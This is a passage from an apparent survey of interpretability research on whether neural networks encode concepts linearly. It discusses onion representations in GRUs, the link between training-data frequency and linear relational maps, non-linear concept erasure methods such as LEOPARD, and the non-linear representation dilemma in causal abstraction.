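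They tested three hypotheses by editing the stored vector and checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence. For the two linear hypotheses, they used a variant of distributed alignment search to look for a separate subspace for each symbol, or for each pair of adjacent symbols. For the onion hypothesis, they learned one vector per symbol and a scale for each position, then replaced a symbol by adding the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled for that position. The table shows the share of successful edits.

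| Size of stored vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per symbol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per adjacent pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

For the two smallest network sizes, the result contradicts the subspace hypothesis as well as the stricter claim that each concept has a single direction, at least when the concept is "the symbol in position j". The networks with 512 or more dimensions had a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks have too few dimensions for this, since 30 symbols in each position would require about 300 distinguishable directions in 64 dimensions. They suspect that large language models could have a similar problem because they handle so many features, but the study did not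 test any.

In the bottom row, onion edits also worked in the large networks, where linear subspaces exist, so a successful non-linear edit doesn't show that the encoding is non-linear. The stronger evidence is that linear edits failed in the small networks while the onion edit succeeded. The networks' size alone doesn't explain that failure, because the linear search did work on equally small networks that solved a version of the task without feeding their own outputs back in.

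### Facts that become linear with repetition

Training data may also affect whether a linear method works. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map, plus a constant, meant to turn the representation of the subject (*France*) into that of the answer (*Paris*). They scored the map by causality, the share of cases in which an edit based on it changed the model's answer to the answer for another subject. They then counted how often the subject and answer occurred together in the training text.

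Causality correlated with these counts at 0.82 across relations and training stages. On average, it exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, whose training the researchers could follow, it made no difference how early in training the pairs reached the threshold. Causality and accuracy were usually linked, but the relation between stars and their constellations was an exception. OLMo 7B got 84% of these pairs right, but causality was only 44%. The pairs had occurred together about 21 times on average.

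The model can therefore recall some facts through a process that one linear map doesn't capture. This counts against the strong claim that everything in a network is linear, but not against the subspace hypothesis, because the map approximates a computation across many layers and the hypothesis is about where a single layer holds information about a concept. Merullo and colleagues also acknowledge that linear representations of common concepts might be easier to find rather than more prevalent, and a low score on the four criteria is ambiguous in the same way.

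*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) differs from Lee and colleagues on the evidence from language models. It reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model realizes a causal variable through a non-linear representation, and it classes the circles as multi-dimensional but linear. Researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, so the absence of such a case is only moderate evidence that none exists.

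### Checks for a candidate that scores badly

A first check is to erase the candidate subspace, train a linear and a non-linear probe on what remains, and test both on new texts. If the linear probe can still predict the concept, the subspace is badly fitted or the labelled sample doesn't represent the new texts. If only the non-linear probe can, the classes still differ in something other than their means, which could be due to a curved encoding or a correlated feature. In the verb example, a probe could use the verb itself as a clue to its number. Running the comparison separately for each verb rules out this explanation, because the verb no longer varies.

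A linear probe and a standard neural network can both miss information that the model uses, so failure of both doesn't show that the information is absent. In the GRUs with 64 dimensions, both failed to recover the sequence from the stored vector. The only probes that succeeded decoded the symbols one by one and subtracted each before decoding the next.

The next check is to enlarge the subspace and see how containment and stability change. For the days of the week, going from a line to the plane brings all four criteria to their ideal values. In the example where length encodes number, the plane fixes erasure and encapsulation but fails containment and stability. However, enlarging a tilted line gives a similar pattern. In the milder verb example, replacing LEACE's tilted line with the whole plane brings erasure and encapsulation to zero, but raises the containment score from 0.13 to 0.61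 bits and the stability score from 0.22 to 0.61. Rotating the line by 35 degrees would have brought all four to zero. One should therefore look for a better subspace of the same size before concluding that the concept needs more dimensions or has a non-linear encoding.

The output matrix allows a more direct check at the last layer. The log-odds of *walk* against *walks* equal (e(walk) − e(walks)) · h, so only the component of h along one line affects the choice between these two forms. For a single verb whose forms are single tokens, the encoding of number therefore can't be curved there, but the lines for different verbs can point in different directions. A better line than LEACE's should exist if the difference vectors for all the listed pairs are nearly parallel, but one line isn't enough if they spread over several dimensions. Guerner and colleagues measured their line at the last layer,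 so comparing the difference vectors would help to explain the missing 22%, and it requires no labelled texts or probe.

### Erasure beyond linear probes

Non-linear erasure aims to defeat non-linear probes as well as linear ones. One approach is to apply linear erasure in the larger space that a kernel creates, as Vargas and Cotterell did for gender bias. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) does this by training a projection against a probe, as in R-LACE. However, protection against one kernel may not extend to others, as Ravfogel and his co-authors found for gender.

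For example, suppose a coordinate is −1 or 1 equally often for singular verbs. For plural verbs, it is 0 three quarters of the time and −2 or 2 one eighth of the time each. Both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the class averages are the same even with a kernel that adds the square of the coordinate, and there is nothing to remove. But the rule "singular if the coordinate is −1 or 1" still classifies every verb correctly.

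Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, judge that kernel methods fall short of removing the concept completely. Their alternative, LEOPARD, looks for an orthogonal projection after which the classes have the same distribution, not just the same mean. It minimizes a distance called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity within class 1) + (average similarity within class 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the classes)

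The similarity of two points is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With enough data, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it would detect the difference in the example above. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. A "cascaded" version first removes LEACE's directions with an orthogonal projection and then matches the distributions in the remaining subspace, because training may otherwise leave small differences between the class means.

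The method suits this question because it assumes the linear subspace hypothesis but tests the result with non-linear probes. If it has to delete much more than the concept, that is evidence against the hypothesis. The table compares the cascaded version with FaRM and KRaM, two methods that erase a concept with a neural network instead of a projection. The first dataset contains BERT representations of biographies, with gender as the concept and profession as the other task. The second contains tweets, with the author's dialect (a stand-in for race) as the concept and sentiment as the other task. The numbers are accuracies in percent, and guessing gives 53.5% for gender and 50% for dialect.

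| Data | Method | Dimensions kept | Concept | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | None | 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| | LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| | LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| | FaRM | – | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| | KRaM | – | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| Tweets | None | – | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| | LEOPARD | 15 | 57.2 | 70.2 |
| | FaRM | – | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| | KRaM | – | 53.7 | 73.9 |

On the biographies, deleting one direction was enough to defeat linear probes, but LEOPARD had to delete more than 600 dimensions to bring non-linear probes close to guessing. Gender and profession are correlated in these texts, so any map that preserves profession also preserves clues to gender. The 600 deleted dimensions are therefore not a measure of how many dimensions gender occupies. Giving up linearity did not help for gender. The neural networks, which can bend the space freely, lost even more information about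 profession than LEOPARD did. They also lost more information from GloVe word vectors. There, LEOPARD brought accuracy on male-leaning versus female-leaning words down to 51.8%, while the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements fell from 0.70 to 0.64, compared with 0.57 for FaRM and 0.58 for KRaM.

The tweets are a better candidate for a non-linear encoding. The dataset is balanced for dialect and sentiment, so a correlation between the two can't easily explain the loss. Both neural networks also erased more of the dialect while preserving more of the sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger interpret this as a limitation of linear projections when the encoding is non-linear. However, the representations came from an encoder already fine-tuned for sentiment, and they judged erasure with probes, so the comparison doesn't show where the remaining information is. In his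 later work on MUtE, Saillenfest still describes non-linear erasure as an open problem.

### When any map is allowed

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that if linear tests fail, finding the concept with a flexible non-linear map is no evidence that the network encodes it. Distributed alignment search rotates the representation, swaps some of the new coordinates between two inputs, and rotates the result back. The paper generalizes this method by allowing any invertible map in place of the rotation. It proves that, under fairly weak conditions, for any network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs, some such map aligns the two. The main conditions are that different inputs lead to different internal states and that the internal states can produce every possible output.

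Suppose the representations of four texts lie at arbitrary points, and the model continues the texts with *walk*, *walks*, *go* and *goes*. An unrestricted map can send these points to the corners of a square, with the verb on the horizontal axis and number on the vertical. Giving the *walk* text the vertical coordinate of the *goes* text moves it to the *walks* corner. Mapping that corner back gives the representation of the *walks* text, so the model continues with *walks*. The swap works perfectly even though the original points were arbitrary, because the map supplied all the structure.

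The experiments support this. On the previous section's task of choosing between *Mary* and *John*, flexible maps achieved 100% accuracy after swaps in language models with random, untrained weights. They also succeeded in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues note that using only linear maps avoids the problem. Their dilemma is that linear maps would miss a concept that the model encodes non-linearly, but there is no principled rule for how much flexibility to allow.

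One answer is to defend the restriction to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the choice of permitted maps as part of the larger question of which operations on a network can show that it implements an algorithm. On this view, linearity is a substantive assumption about how networks encode information, which evidence can support. The lack of a known non-linear case in large language models then counts in its favour, subject to the reservation given earlier.

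*Parasite Features* (2026) complicates this defence, because even linear maps can connect unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesized variable. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one of the paper's experiments, such a map found a pathway through which the subject's gender controlled the verb's number. The paper still recommends trying flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether the resulting pathway is real.

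Sutter and colleagues' results suggest one such check: fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map works equally well there, its success on the trained model is not evidence about what the model learned. They also found that simpler maps sufficed as training progressed, so how flexible a map must be to succeed may be more informative than whether a sufficiently flexible one succeeds.
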